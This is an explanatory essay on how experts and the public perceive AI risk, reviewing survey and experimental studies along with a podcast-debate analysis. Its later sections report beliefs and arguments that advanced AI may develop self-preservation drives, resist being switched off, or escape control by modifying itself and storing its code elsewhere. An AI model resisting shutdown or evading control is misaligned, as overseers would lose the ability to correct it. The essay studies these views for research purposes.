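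In a 1999 survey of the Swedish population, Sjöberg's team found that people thought information technology was much riskier for others than for themselves. This surprised the researchers, because most technologies they had studied had shown little difference. Sjöberg's explanation is that people believed, rightly or wrongly, that they could protect themselves. The worries at the time were about viruses and credit card fraud, and a careful user can take precautions against both.

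Nobody could escape human extinction by being careful, so it leaves no gap between personal and general risk. Developers might instead be optimistic about their own lab, trusting its precautions and doubting everyone else's, much as drivers trust their own driving. Sjöberg interprets the gap between personal and general risk partly as a tendency to discount other people's ability or willingness to control a danger. Developers who think this way could be calm about their own work but still give a high estimate of the risk from AI as a whole.

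Someone with no personal control over a hazard has to rely on the people in charge. Yet in most studies that Sjöberg reviews, trust explained only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk. One study found a much stronger relationship, but it had measured trust and perceived risk with similar agree-or-disagree statements. Sjöberg tested this shared format and found that it could have inflated the result. The same problem could affect surveys that use similar statements to measure beliefs about controlling AI and expectations of catastrophe.

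### Good feelings and low risk

Control could also lower perceived risk indirectly, by making people feel better about a technology. In the affect heuristic, people judge a technology's risks and benefits by their overall good or bad feeling about it, so someone who likes nuclear power will see its benefits as large and its risks as small.

Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether people rely on feeling to judge risks and benefits in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000). In one experiment, participants rated the risks and benefits of various hazards, and some participants had to do so under time pressure. Those who had to hurry tended more strongly to rate a hazard as high in benefit and low in risk, or the reverse, as one would expect if they relied more on feeling.

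In a second experiment, participants read about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Those who read that a technology had large benefits tended to judge it less risky, even though the text hadn't mentioned risk. Those who read that its risks were low tended to judge it more beneficial.

These results are more direct evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed something and observed the effect. But the second result may have less to do with emotion, since a reader who learns that a technology is very useful might infer that companies and regulators have worked hard to make it safe. The time-pressure result is harder to explain this way, but that result applies less well to researchers who have thought about AI for years.

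Across the 30 hazards in 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost no relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. This result can be reconciled with the affect heuristic if people differ a lot in which technologies they like. One group of people judged the risks and another judged the benefits, so the study couldn't show whether one person's feeling about a technology influences both judgments, unless that feeling was widely shared.

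Finucane's experiments support the idea that a good feeling lowers perceived risk. Neither experiment changed how controllable a hazard seemed, so separate evidence is needed to show that a sense of control produces the good feeling. Griffiths found that emotional wording mainly affects ratings of control and choice. This suggests that emotion and perceived control are connected, but it shows emotion influencing judgments of control, not the reverse.

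### A thousand risks, including AI

The 1978 list has only thirty hazards, and none is much like AI. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) assembled the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, including artificial intelligence. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were on a scale from −100 to 100, and a second group of 2,360 rated them on the usual nine qualities. Each person rated only some of the items, so each average risk rating comes from about 150 people.

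With so many hazards, the two familiar dimensions, dread and unknown risk, were less distinct. One dimension, which combined dread with several qualities that usually belong to unknown risk, explained much more of the variation than any other. Its correlation with perceived risk was 0.82. The second dimension explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth.

The nine qualities together explained 82% of the variation in average perceived risk. Adding data on the words people associate with each hazard raised this to 91%, partly because the associations captured emotional qualities that the nine ratings missed. Because the ratings are averages, Sjöberg's objection applies to these high percentages, and they do little to explain why two people disagree.

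Hussain and colleagues don't report AI's position in their article, although they have put the ratings online. Its position would not reflect current opinion, because they finished collecting data on 10 October 2022, shortly before the public launch of ChatGPT. The raters saw only the words "artificial intelligence", which could make one person think of a spam filter and another of a superintelligence.

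A "how risky or safe" rating also isn't a probability, because it specifies no event or deadline. A score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of anything. The 1978 scale comes closer because participants rated the risk of dying, but its scores only compare hazards with one another. Most of the hazards in these studies are also familiar and have already killed people, so participants could draw on news reports and experience, which nobody can do for human extinction.

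The difference matters because perceived risk seems to depend more on how bad an outcome would be than on how likely it is. Sjöberg concludes that severity matters most once the probability passes a fairly low threshold. People who define risk mainly by its consequences also tend to give higher ratings than those who define it mainly by probability. Two researchers who both put the probability of extinction from AI at 1% could therefore rate AI very differently on a scale like the Basel one, if one focuses on the probability and the other on the consequences.

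## Do experts judge the risks of AI differently from the public?

Psychologists used to explain public arguments over technology by saying that experts judge a risk by how many people it kills, while everyone else judges it by how much they dread it. Much of the evidence came from *Rating the Risks*, a 1979 article by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein. If this held for AI, the public should be more alarmed than the experts, and the experts should mostly agree with one another.

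### Do experts just count deaths?

Slovic and colleagues asked a small group of risk experts and three groups of lay people to rate the same 30 hazards. For 25 of the hazards, they found technical estimates of how many people died each year. The experts' average ratings correlated at 0.92 with these estimates, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Squaring these correlations shows that estimated annual deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but at most 38% in the lay groups'.

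Lay people did take deaths into account, though. Among the students and the members of the League of Women Voters, four things together predicted the risk ratings almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95): people's own estimates of yearly deaths, how many times more deaths they expected in a disastrous year, and their ratings of dread and severity. Allowing for disastrous years is reasonable, particularly with a technology too new to have had one.

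Experts can't judge the risk of an AI catastrophe by annual deaths, because no such catastrophe has happened. They could calculate expected deaths instead. An expert who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% would get about 80 million expected deaths, or roughly a million a year, which is close to the number of people killed on the world's roads. An expert who puts the chance at 0.01% would get about 10,000 a year. Both judge the risk by its death toll, as experts do according to the older theory, but their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

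The theory also has weaker support than its fame suggests. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judge risks differently or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in traits that can affect risk judgments, such as age, education and gender.

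*An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports that only one earlier study had tested whether experts are more accurate, and its experts were a mixed group of 15 people. Wright and colleagues ran a new test with insurance underwriters, who assess risks for a living, and university students. They found that both groups had trouble with the size of the numbers but were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. This is discouraging for AI forecasts, because experts who estimate the risk of extinction at 0.4% and 3% agree that humanity will probably survive and disagree only about the size of a number.

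Experts and the public also sometimes rank risks differently. Ann Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls from around the same time, the public was most worried about chemical waste and water pollution, and ranked indoor air pollution much lower. The experts and the public weren't answering the same survey, so some of the gap may come from differences in the questions.

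### Experts who disagree with each other

Studies of other technologies have found large differences among experts. In *Intuitive toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) asked toxicologists and members of the public about the risks of chemicals. The two groups answered very differently, but toxicologists' answers also depended on whether they worked in industry, universities or government. The toxicologists were sharply divided on whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. AI researchers face a similar problem when they use tests of current systems to predict how much more capable ones will behave.

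In 1993, Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith reported a similar pattern among about a thousand scientists and engineers they had asked about nuclear waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, respondents at universities or in state and local government also saw greater risks than those who worked for federal organizations or private laboratories, or as business consultants.

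People who work on AI may also have interests that affect their opinions. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public in 2025, most of them in Europe. Among the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be free to train AI on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin see a potential conflict of interest, since easier access to data could help practitioners' careers. Still, 64% of the practitioners opposed this, although many of them presumably had the same incentive.

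These studies are a good reason to ask where an AI expert works, and in what field, before treating their estimate as typical. They don't show that employers change anyone's mind, because people who already consider a technology safe may be more willing to work for a company that makes it. They also don't provide a rule for correcting individual estimates, because people in industry don't always give low ones. Dario Amodei's estimate, for example, is 10% to 25%, at least twice the median among AI researchers.

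### Seventy-one possible futures

To compare experts' views of AI with the public's, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2026), in *Charting the AI perception gap*, surveyed about 1,100 German adults, chosen to be representative of the population, and 119 academic AI experts, mostly from Germany. Each participant rated 15 statements, randomly picked from a list of 71, about what AI might do within ten years. The statements ranged from AI being humorous to AI destroying humanity.

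For each statement, participants used six-point scales to rate how likely it was, how risky and useful it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to 100. The table shows the averages across all 71 statements and for six individual statements.

| Within ten years | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public | Overall value: experts | Overall value: public |
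|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 statements | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 | −4 | −20 |
| AI carries out medical diagnoses | 79 | 47 | 5 | 21 | 61 | 16 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 | −92 | −66 |
| AI is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 | −4 | −22 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 | −51 | −46 |
| AI considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 | −78 | −43 |
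| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 | −81 | −43 |

On average, experts thought the statements were more likely to come true, less risky and more useful than the public did. But they thought some outcomes were less likely, including loss of control and the destruction of humanity. On the original scale from 1 ("will not happen") to 6 ("will happen"), the public rated loss of control 4.0 on average, and experts rated it 2.9. For the destruction of humanity, the averages were 3.0 and 1.6.

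Both groups thought losing control was much more likely than destruction, by 52 points among experts and 38 among the public. Apparently, many people in both groups could imagine humanity losing control of AI within ten years and surviving at least that long. Few participants rated both outcomes, so we can't tell how closely any one person linked them.

The experts' averages for single statements are imprecise because each person rated only 15 statements, so each statement was rated by only about 25 experts, compared with about 230 members of the public. Group membership accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the four kinds of rating combined, so differences within each group were far larger than differences between the groups.

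Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too. About 78% of the experts were men, compared with 48% of the public, and the experts' median age was about 37, against the public's 51. Brauner and colleagues didn't adjust for either difference when they compared the groups' averages, so gender and age, rather than expertise, may explain some of the gap. The answers are also old for this field. Petrova (2026) notes in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* that the survey took place in early 2023, soon after generative AI became front-page news.

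The public isn't more alarmed than experts in every survey. In one run by the organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a slightly lower median probability of AI-caused extinction than the tournament's AI experts did. Much of the difference between the two studies could come from how they chose their experts. The tournament's AI experts had volunteered to forecast catastrophes, while Brauner's team found theirs through academic contacts, journals and conferences.

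### Weighing risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit contributed to each person's overall view of AI. They averaged each person's ratings across the statements and fitted a separate formula for each group:

experts: overall value ≈ −10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: overall value ≈ −4 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

If two experts see the same benefits in AI but one rates the risk 50 points higher, her overall rating will be about 10 points lower, according to the formula. For two members of the public, the difference would be 18 points. Benefits counted about three times as much as risks in experts' overall ratings, and about twice as much in the public's.

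The public viewed AI more negatively than the experts did mainly because it saw more risk and less benefit. The different weights the two groups gave to risk and benefit explain very little of the gap. Putting the public's average risk (35) and benefit (−5) into the experts' formula gives an overall value of −20, the same as the public's actual average.

Experts also linked risk and benefit less closely than the public did. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI usually saw less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), as the affect heuristic predicts, but the correlation among experts was only −0.30. Many experts must therefore have seen either large risks and large benefits or little of both. The first combination fits the AI Impacts survey, in which many researchers were both worried and hopeful.

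### A bad outcome or a likely one?

The experts rated the destruction of humanity as a worse outcome than the public did (−81 compared with −43), but they also thought it was much less likely. If a survey measured only overall feelings about this outcome, and not how likely people thought it was, the experts would look more worried than the public.

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner's team analyzed only the public's answers and found that average risk and benefit ratings explained 96.4% of the variation in overall value across the 71 statements. Likelihood ratings had no significant relationship with overall value. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how probable someone thinks a scenario is from knowing that they feel very negative about it.

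Quick ratings may not measure severity well. On average, the public rated AI destroying humanity slightly less negatively than AI deciding on hiring, promotions and dismissals (−43 compared with −46), though hardly anyone can believe that extinction would be the better outcome. Some participants may have found extinction too implausible to have strong feelings about it, and others may have answered without much thought, since the typical participant finished the survey in under ten minutes.

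Surveys of optimism about AI have a similar limitation, since an expert who expects AI to improve how people do their jobs could still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *A 50-Point Gap*, Stanford University's annual AI report found that 73% of US experts expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, 50 percentage points more than the public.

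Participants may also have reacted to how independent the AI in each scenario seemed. Petrova describes an exploratory analysis in which the 71 scenarios formed two main clusters, one of supportive systems, such as health monitors, and one of systems that act on their own, for example by making political decisions or determining how wars are fought. The public was much quicker to treat the second cluster as a severe threat. The clusters resemble the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" that Field describes, but they are groups of scenarios, so they don't show that people fall into two camps.

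### Do frightening headlines change people's minds?

If dread pushes estimates up, reading about extinction might make people think it more likely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect of news about AI's existential risks in three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about these risks, others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across topics.

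In the first experiment, the existential-risk headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. The third experiment found a similar effect of 0.25 points. When its participants used a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

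These results are weak evidence that headlines raise p(doom). For the capability question, participants were asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person can think AI capable of killing everyone without expecting it to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the ambiguity after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood within ten years and about impact. Even then, the consistent effect was on capability. Participants who had never heard the argument for existential risk would have learned something from the headlines, so this effect may not have come from dread.

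Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is as strange as the German ratings of extinction. The scale may partly explain this, because someone who has given mass unemployment a 9 out of 10 can rate human extinction only one point higher.

The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI is already causing, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that it does. In the first experiment, participants who had read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, they rated the impact of those harms lower, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the drop fell just short of significance after correction, and the third experiment didn't reproduce it.

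*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that existential-risk stories could still distract institutions, for example by changing what governments regulate or funders support. The experiments also can't show the effect of reading such stories for years, as many AI safety researchers do, because each participant took part only once.

### Is the public split in two?

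Far more US adults are worried about AI than enthusiastic about it, and many have mixed feelings. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

In 2021, 18% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, a larger share than now, and 37% were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Almost all of the rise in concern happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT became famous and the share who were more concerned rose from 38% to 52%. That share has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

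Introducing an interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, Robert Wiblin describes AI as a rare subject on which Americans mostly agree regardless of politics, race, age or gender. Pew's surveys suggest that part of the public's unease comes from believing that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. But Pew's question about concern and excitement doesn't mention control or catastrophe, so a parent worried about homework and a person worried about extinction would give the same answer.

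Many people also expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In another Pew survey, described in Communications of the ACM, 62% of 11,004 adults expected AI to have a major effect on workers within two decades, but only 28% expected a major effect on themselves. Some people are probably right to expect less effect on themselves, since retired people have no job to lose. But extinction would affect everyone, so worry about jobs may be a poor guide to how people think about extinction.

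A single question about feelings could hide distinct groups among respondents. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) looked for such groups in the answers 5,255 US adults gave to nine Pew questions in August 2024. Six questions were about specific worries, including biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal information and job losses, and the other three were about excitement, trust and regulation. None mentioned extinction or a loss of human control.

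Rafe and colleagues used latent class analysis, which assumes that the population consists of several hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. The probability of a person's full set of answers is then

P(answers) = sum over groups of ( group's share × product over questions of P(answer | group) )

A computer searches for the shares and patterns that make the real answers most likely. The product is valid only if answers are independent within each group, meaning that once we know someone's group, their answer about job losses gives no further clue to their answer about bias. Rafe and colleagues chose four groups, listed here from least to most worried.

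| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer about the six worries |
|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | No single answer, but often "not too concerned" or "not at all concerned" |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" |

The shares have a single peak, among the Concerned Pragmatists, so this analysis doesn't suggest two opposing camps either. Even in the least worried group, only 44% were more excited than concerned about AI, and only 38% trusted it with important decisions.

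The four groups may largely be slices of one continuous scale. The typical answer rises by almost one response option from each group to the next, and latent class analysis would divide people into groups even if concern varied smoothly. The fit also kept improving up to seven groups, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. They chose four because the improvement had slowed and a fifth group would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. The method also assumes that answers to different questions are independent within each group, but they weren't for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions.

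Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind, not only in how much they worry. Their best evidence comes from a question about whether AI or people drive better. The Moderate Skeptics had the least faith in AI drivers, although two other groups were more worried about AI in general. But the differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

Age, party, income, education and other background characteristics together only slightly improved predictions of which group a person belonged to. Gender was the strongest predictor of being in the least worried group. Men had about twice the odds that women did of being in that group rather than among the Concerned Pragmatists. This makes it more important to consider the large share of men among Brauner's experts when comparing them with the public.

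Rafe and colleagues summarize a study of 2,700 US adults in 2020 that covered the benefits of AI as well as its risks, and was therefore better able to detect mixed feelings. One third were negative about AI and 28.5% were ambivalent. The rest were lukewarm, unclear or indifferent, and no group was purely positive in this study either.

The 2024 answers also allow a rough test of whether some people worry more about everything, which we would expect if a general tendency to dread things raises estimates of AI risk. Pew asked the same people about six driving hazards, including speeding, drunk driving and drivers distracted by their phones. The Extreme Alarm group rated all six as more serious problems than any other group did.

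However, the two groups most worried about AI differed only slightly on most of the traffic hazards. On a scale where 1 is a major problem and 3 is no problem, distracted drivers averaged 1.45 in the least worried group, 1.20 among the Concerned Pragmatists and 1.19 in the Extreme Alarm group. The two most worried groups differed most on the danger to cyclists and pedestrians, with averages of 1.65 and 1.54. Some of the overall pattern may also come from how people answer surveys, since those who tend to choose the strongest option will seem more worried about both AI and traffic.

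## Do worried and unworried experts disagree about control?

Worried and unworried experts could disagree about many things besides control, such as whether very powerful AI will arrive at all. To find the beliefs that separate them, Field asked 111 AI experts how much they agreed with nine statements.

### Who answered, and what they rated

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% responded. Most of the people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Field also wrote to around 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey.

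The statements came from interviews in which Vael Gates presented AI experts with standard arguments for existential risk. Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments from 42 of these interviews, and turned nine of those points into statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In this survey, AGI means AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

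The table gives the average rating in each group, starting with the statement on which safety researchers and academics differed most.

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
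| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
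| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The group of safety researchers is very small. Field's percentages for each profession are consistent with 86 answers, from 57 academics, 14 people in industry, 8 safety researchers and 7 others. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

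### The AI's drives and the off switch

The phrase "uncontrollable agent" combines the belief that advanced AI will have drives of its own with the belief that people won't be able to stop it. Field's groups disagreed much more about whether people could stop AI than about whether it would have its own drives.

Safety researchers gave the off-switch statement an average of 1.29, which means at least five of the seven strongly disagreed. The academics' average was 1.64 points higher. The two groups were only 0.36 points apart on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge. An academic can expect AI to resist being shut down and still think people will be able to shut it down.

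These gaps are uncertain because so few safety researchers answered. A rough calculation from the overall spread of answers suggests that the true gap between safety researchers and academics on the off switch could be from about 0.6 to 2.7 points. On self-preservation, safety researchers could be anywhere from half a point below academics to 1.2 points above them. The groups therefore very likely disagree about the off switch, but it is less certain that they disagree more about it than about self-preservation.

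The academics and industry experts weren't confident in the off switch either. Their averages were just below the midpoint of the scale, and only 35% of all respondents agreed with the statement. Its wording may have lowered agreement, since someone who trusts engineers to keep AI under control could still object to "always" and "just". The statement also doesn't specify whether it refers to today's chatbots or a superintelligence, so two people with the same beliefs could give different answers.

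Field also asked experts to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One said it was that AI will eventually act in a way that destroys humans, and another said it was that people can turn AIs off if they misbehave. A third thought the danger was slow damage to society, such as growing inequality and fake news, rather than rogue AI. That expert was worried about catastrophe, but for reasons that the off-switch statement doesn't cover.

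Beliefs about the off switch also varied with opinions on whether and when to build AGI. Respondents who thought people should never build AGI rated the off-switch statement 1.8 on average, while those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement 3.4.

### Two sets of beliefs, but perhaps not two camps

Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be tools also tended to agree that people can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives tended to think that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field concludes that experts cluster into two worldviews, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

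However, these are clusters of statements, and the paper contains no formal analysis that sorts people into groups. Beliefs can correlate without dividing people into types, just as height and weight correlate without dividing the population into tall, heavy people and short, light ones.

Field's charting method could also have split a continuous range of opinion into two clusters. The chart links two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25 and statistically significant. All three "tool" statements are reassuring, and both "agent" statements are alarming. If every expert were somewhere on a single scale from calm to worried, the reassuring statements would correlate positively with one another and negatively with the alarming ones. The chart would then show two separate clusters, because it links only positively correlated statements.

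On none of the nine statements did experts split evenly between "strongly disagree" and "strongly agree". Such a split would have given a standard deviation of 2, and the highest was 1.32, for the off-switch statement. That is slightly less than if the answers had been spread evenly over the five options. Milder camps are still possible, because an even split between "disagree" and "agree" would give a standard deviation of only 1.

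Among the experts, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both.

A larger study did sort people into groups by their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues report that Luye Bao and colleagues asked 2,352 AI scientists about the technology's risks and benefits, then used latent profile analysis, a close relative of the latent class analysis described above. The largest group (40.9%) was ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits. Another 28.8% were ambiguous, 20.6% were positive, 9.5% were skeptical, and almost nobody was indifferent. These results give no sign that AI scientists divide into enthusiasts and pessimists, though the study was about AI's social impact in general and can't rule out camps on the narrower question of control.

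Field's paper has "P(doom)" in its title but doesn't report any respondent's probability of catastrophe. An expert who agrees that the risks are overstated might put the probability at 0.01%, or at 10% if they believe most colleagues say 30%. The survey therefore links beliefs about control to an attitude towards risk, not to an estimate of it. Even that link may be inflated, because respondents rated both control and risk by agreeing or disagreeing with similar statements. Sjöberg found the same problem in research on trust.

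### Does knowing about AI safety make people worry?

Field also asked how well respondents knew four AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is. Another was scalable oversight, methods for evaluating and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people.

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew the concept at least fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

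Experts who knew these concepts were less likely to hold "tool" beliefs. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that skepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in knowledge account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The seven safety researchers may also account for much of the gap on the off switch. None of them agreed with the off-switch statement, and they were probably among the roughly 20 to 26 respondents who knew scalable oversight well. Without them, the share of that group who agreed would rise from 15% to a little over 20%.

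Concern about AI could also be the reason people know the terms, rather than a result of knowing them. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI's dangers, and some of them go on to join a fellowship where everyone uses the same vocabulary.

Experts can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. While 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation, at most 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, which predicts something close to this. At least 14% must therefore have accepted much of the idea without knowing the term.

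If some experts are less concerned because they know less about AI risk, reading about it should make them more concerned. Field had each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages and then rate the statements again. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a dramatic near future. The fourth was a comparison passage, a *WIRED* article on AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

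This doesn't show that information has no effect, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per passage, and the reading took them less than five minutes. Still, some of their comments sound more like disagreement than ignorance. One reader complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and said that by the same logic transistors would eventually be smaller than the laws of physics allow.

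### What podcast guests argue about

Ratings show which statements people accept, but not the reasoning behind them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for that reasoning in interviews from all but two of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026.

Language models did most of the analysis. DeepSeek and Claude did each step independently, and GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision. The models first summarized what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and supporting premises. They sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, values and definitions. If a guest's argument needed an unstated premise, the models added it.

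The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. They then compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all. In 82% of the pairs, they judged that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The share was only 37% in debates about AI and jobs, where optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things.

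For each contradictory pair, the models looked for the premises that clashed and decided which disagreements were "roots". A disagreement is a root if settling the others wouldn't make it disappear. Koçak and colleagues compared the types of root disagreement with what they would expect if people disagreed about every type of premise equally often:

expected share of a type = premises of that type in both arguments / all premises in both arguments

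For example, if two arguments contain ten premises and four are causal, the expected share of causal disagreements is 40%. The table shows the average of these shares over all pairs with at least one disagreement.

| Type of premise | Expected share | Share of root disagreements | Share of all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 28.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% | 25.3% |
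| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% | 18.7% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Causal claims and forecasts made up about two thirds of the root disagreements, far more than expected. Guests cited many current facts but rarely disagreed about them, perhaps because people tend to support their arguments with facts their opponents accept.

Values made up a smaller share of the root disagreements than expected, but nearly the expected share of all disagreements. Optimists and pessimists do disagree about values, but the models often judged that these disagreements would disappear if the two sides settled something else. For example, someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible will also think it wrong to spend public money on preventing it. The method can detect deeper conflicts over values, since they made up 30% of the root disagreements in the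 debate about AI companions.

Koçak and colleagues point out that an adversarial collaboration, in which worried and unworried forecasters discussed AI risk at length, also traced their disagreement mainly to differences in their causal models and forecasts.

### How far to trust the comparison

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the arguments with the models' own summaries, not with the interviews. The paper describes no similar human check of the later steps, in which the models compared speakers and picked out the roots.

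The models agreed with one another less often in those later steps. For existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the clashes on the final list, and 60% in exactly the same place in the two arguments. Both agreed with the final decision on whether a disagreement was a root in 72.5% of cases. Errors of this size probably wouldn't remove the gap between the expected and actual shares of forecasts, because the gap is so large. The result for values is less secure because it depends on the models identifying the roots correctly.

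The podcast is also a poor guide to how common different views are. Many of its guests are well known for strong opinions, and interviews with guests who have moderate doubts are less interesting. Only 8% of the conclusions about existential risk were neutral, compared with 20% across all AI topics.

The reasons guests give for their views may not be why they hold them. A guest who first felt uneasy about AI and later found arguments for that unease could give the same interview as one whom the arguments had persuaded. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about why guests argue as they do.

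### LeCun against Yampolskiy

LeCun and Yampolskiy gave separate interviews, but the method can still be used to compare their arguments. LeCun concludes that people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures. He expects superintelligence to emerge step by step, starting with systems as smart as a cat, so that engineers can add guardrails at each stage. He compares this to turbojets, which became safe through decades of refinement and without a general theory of safety. He also expects many groups to build AI at the same time, so that good systems can fight rogue ones. Personal AI assistants, in his view, will block attempts at manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

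Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. He argues that a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. Mathematical verification can never give complete certainty, especially about a system that rewrites itself and can store parts of its code elsewhere. People could not recover from an existential catastrophe and learn from it, as they do with ordinary security failures.

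The models found seven disagreements between the two men and classed three as roots:

- **Pace (a forecast).** LeCun expects gradual progress that leaves time for safety measures, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves.
- **Rogue systems (a causal claim).** LeCun thinks good AI systems can contain rogue ones, while Yampolskiy thinks the worst failures would be final.
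- **Lessons from history (a fact).** LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. For Yampolskiy, that record says little about a danger that people can't survive once.

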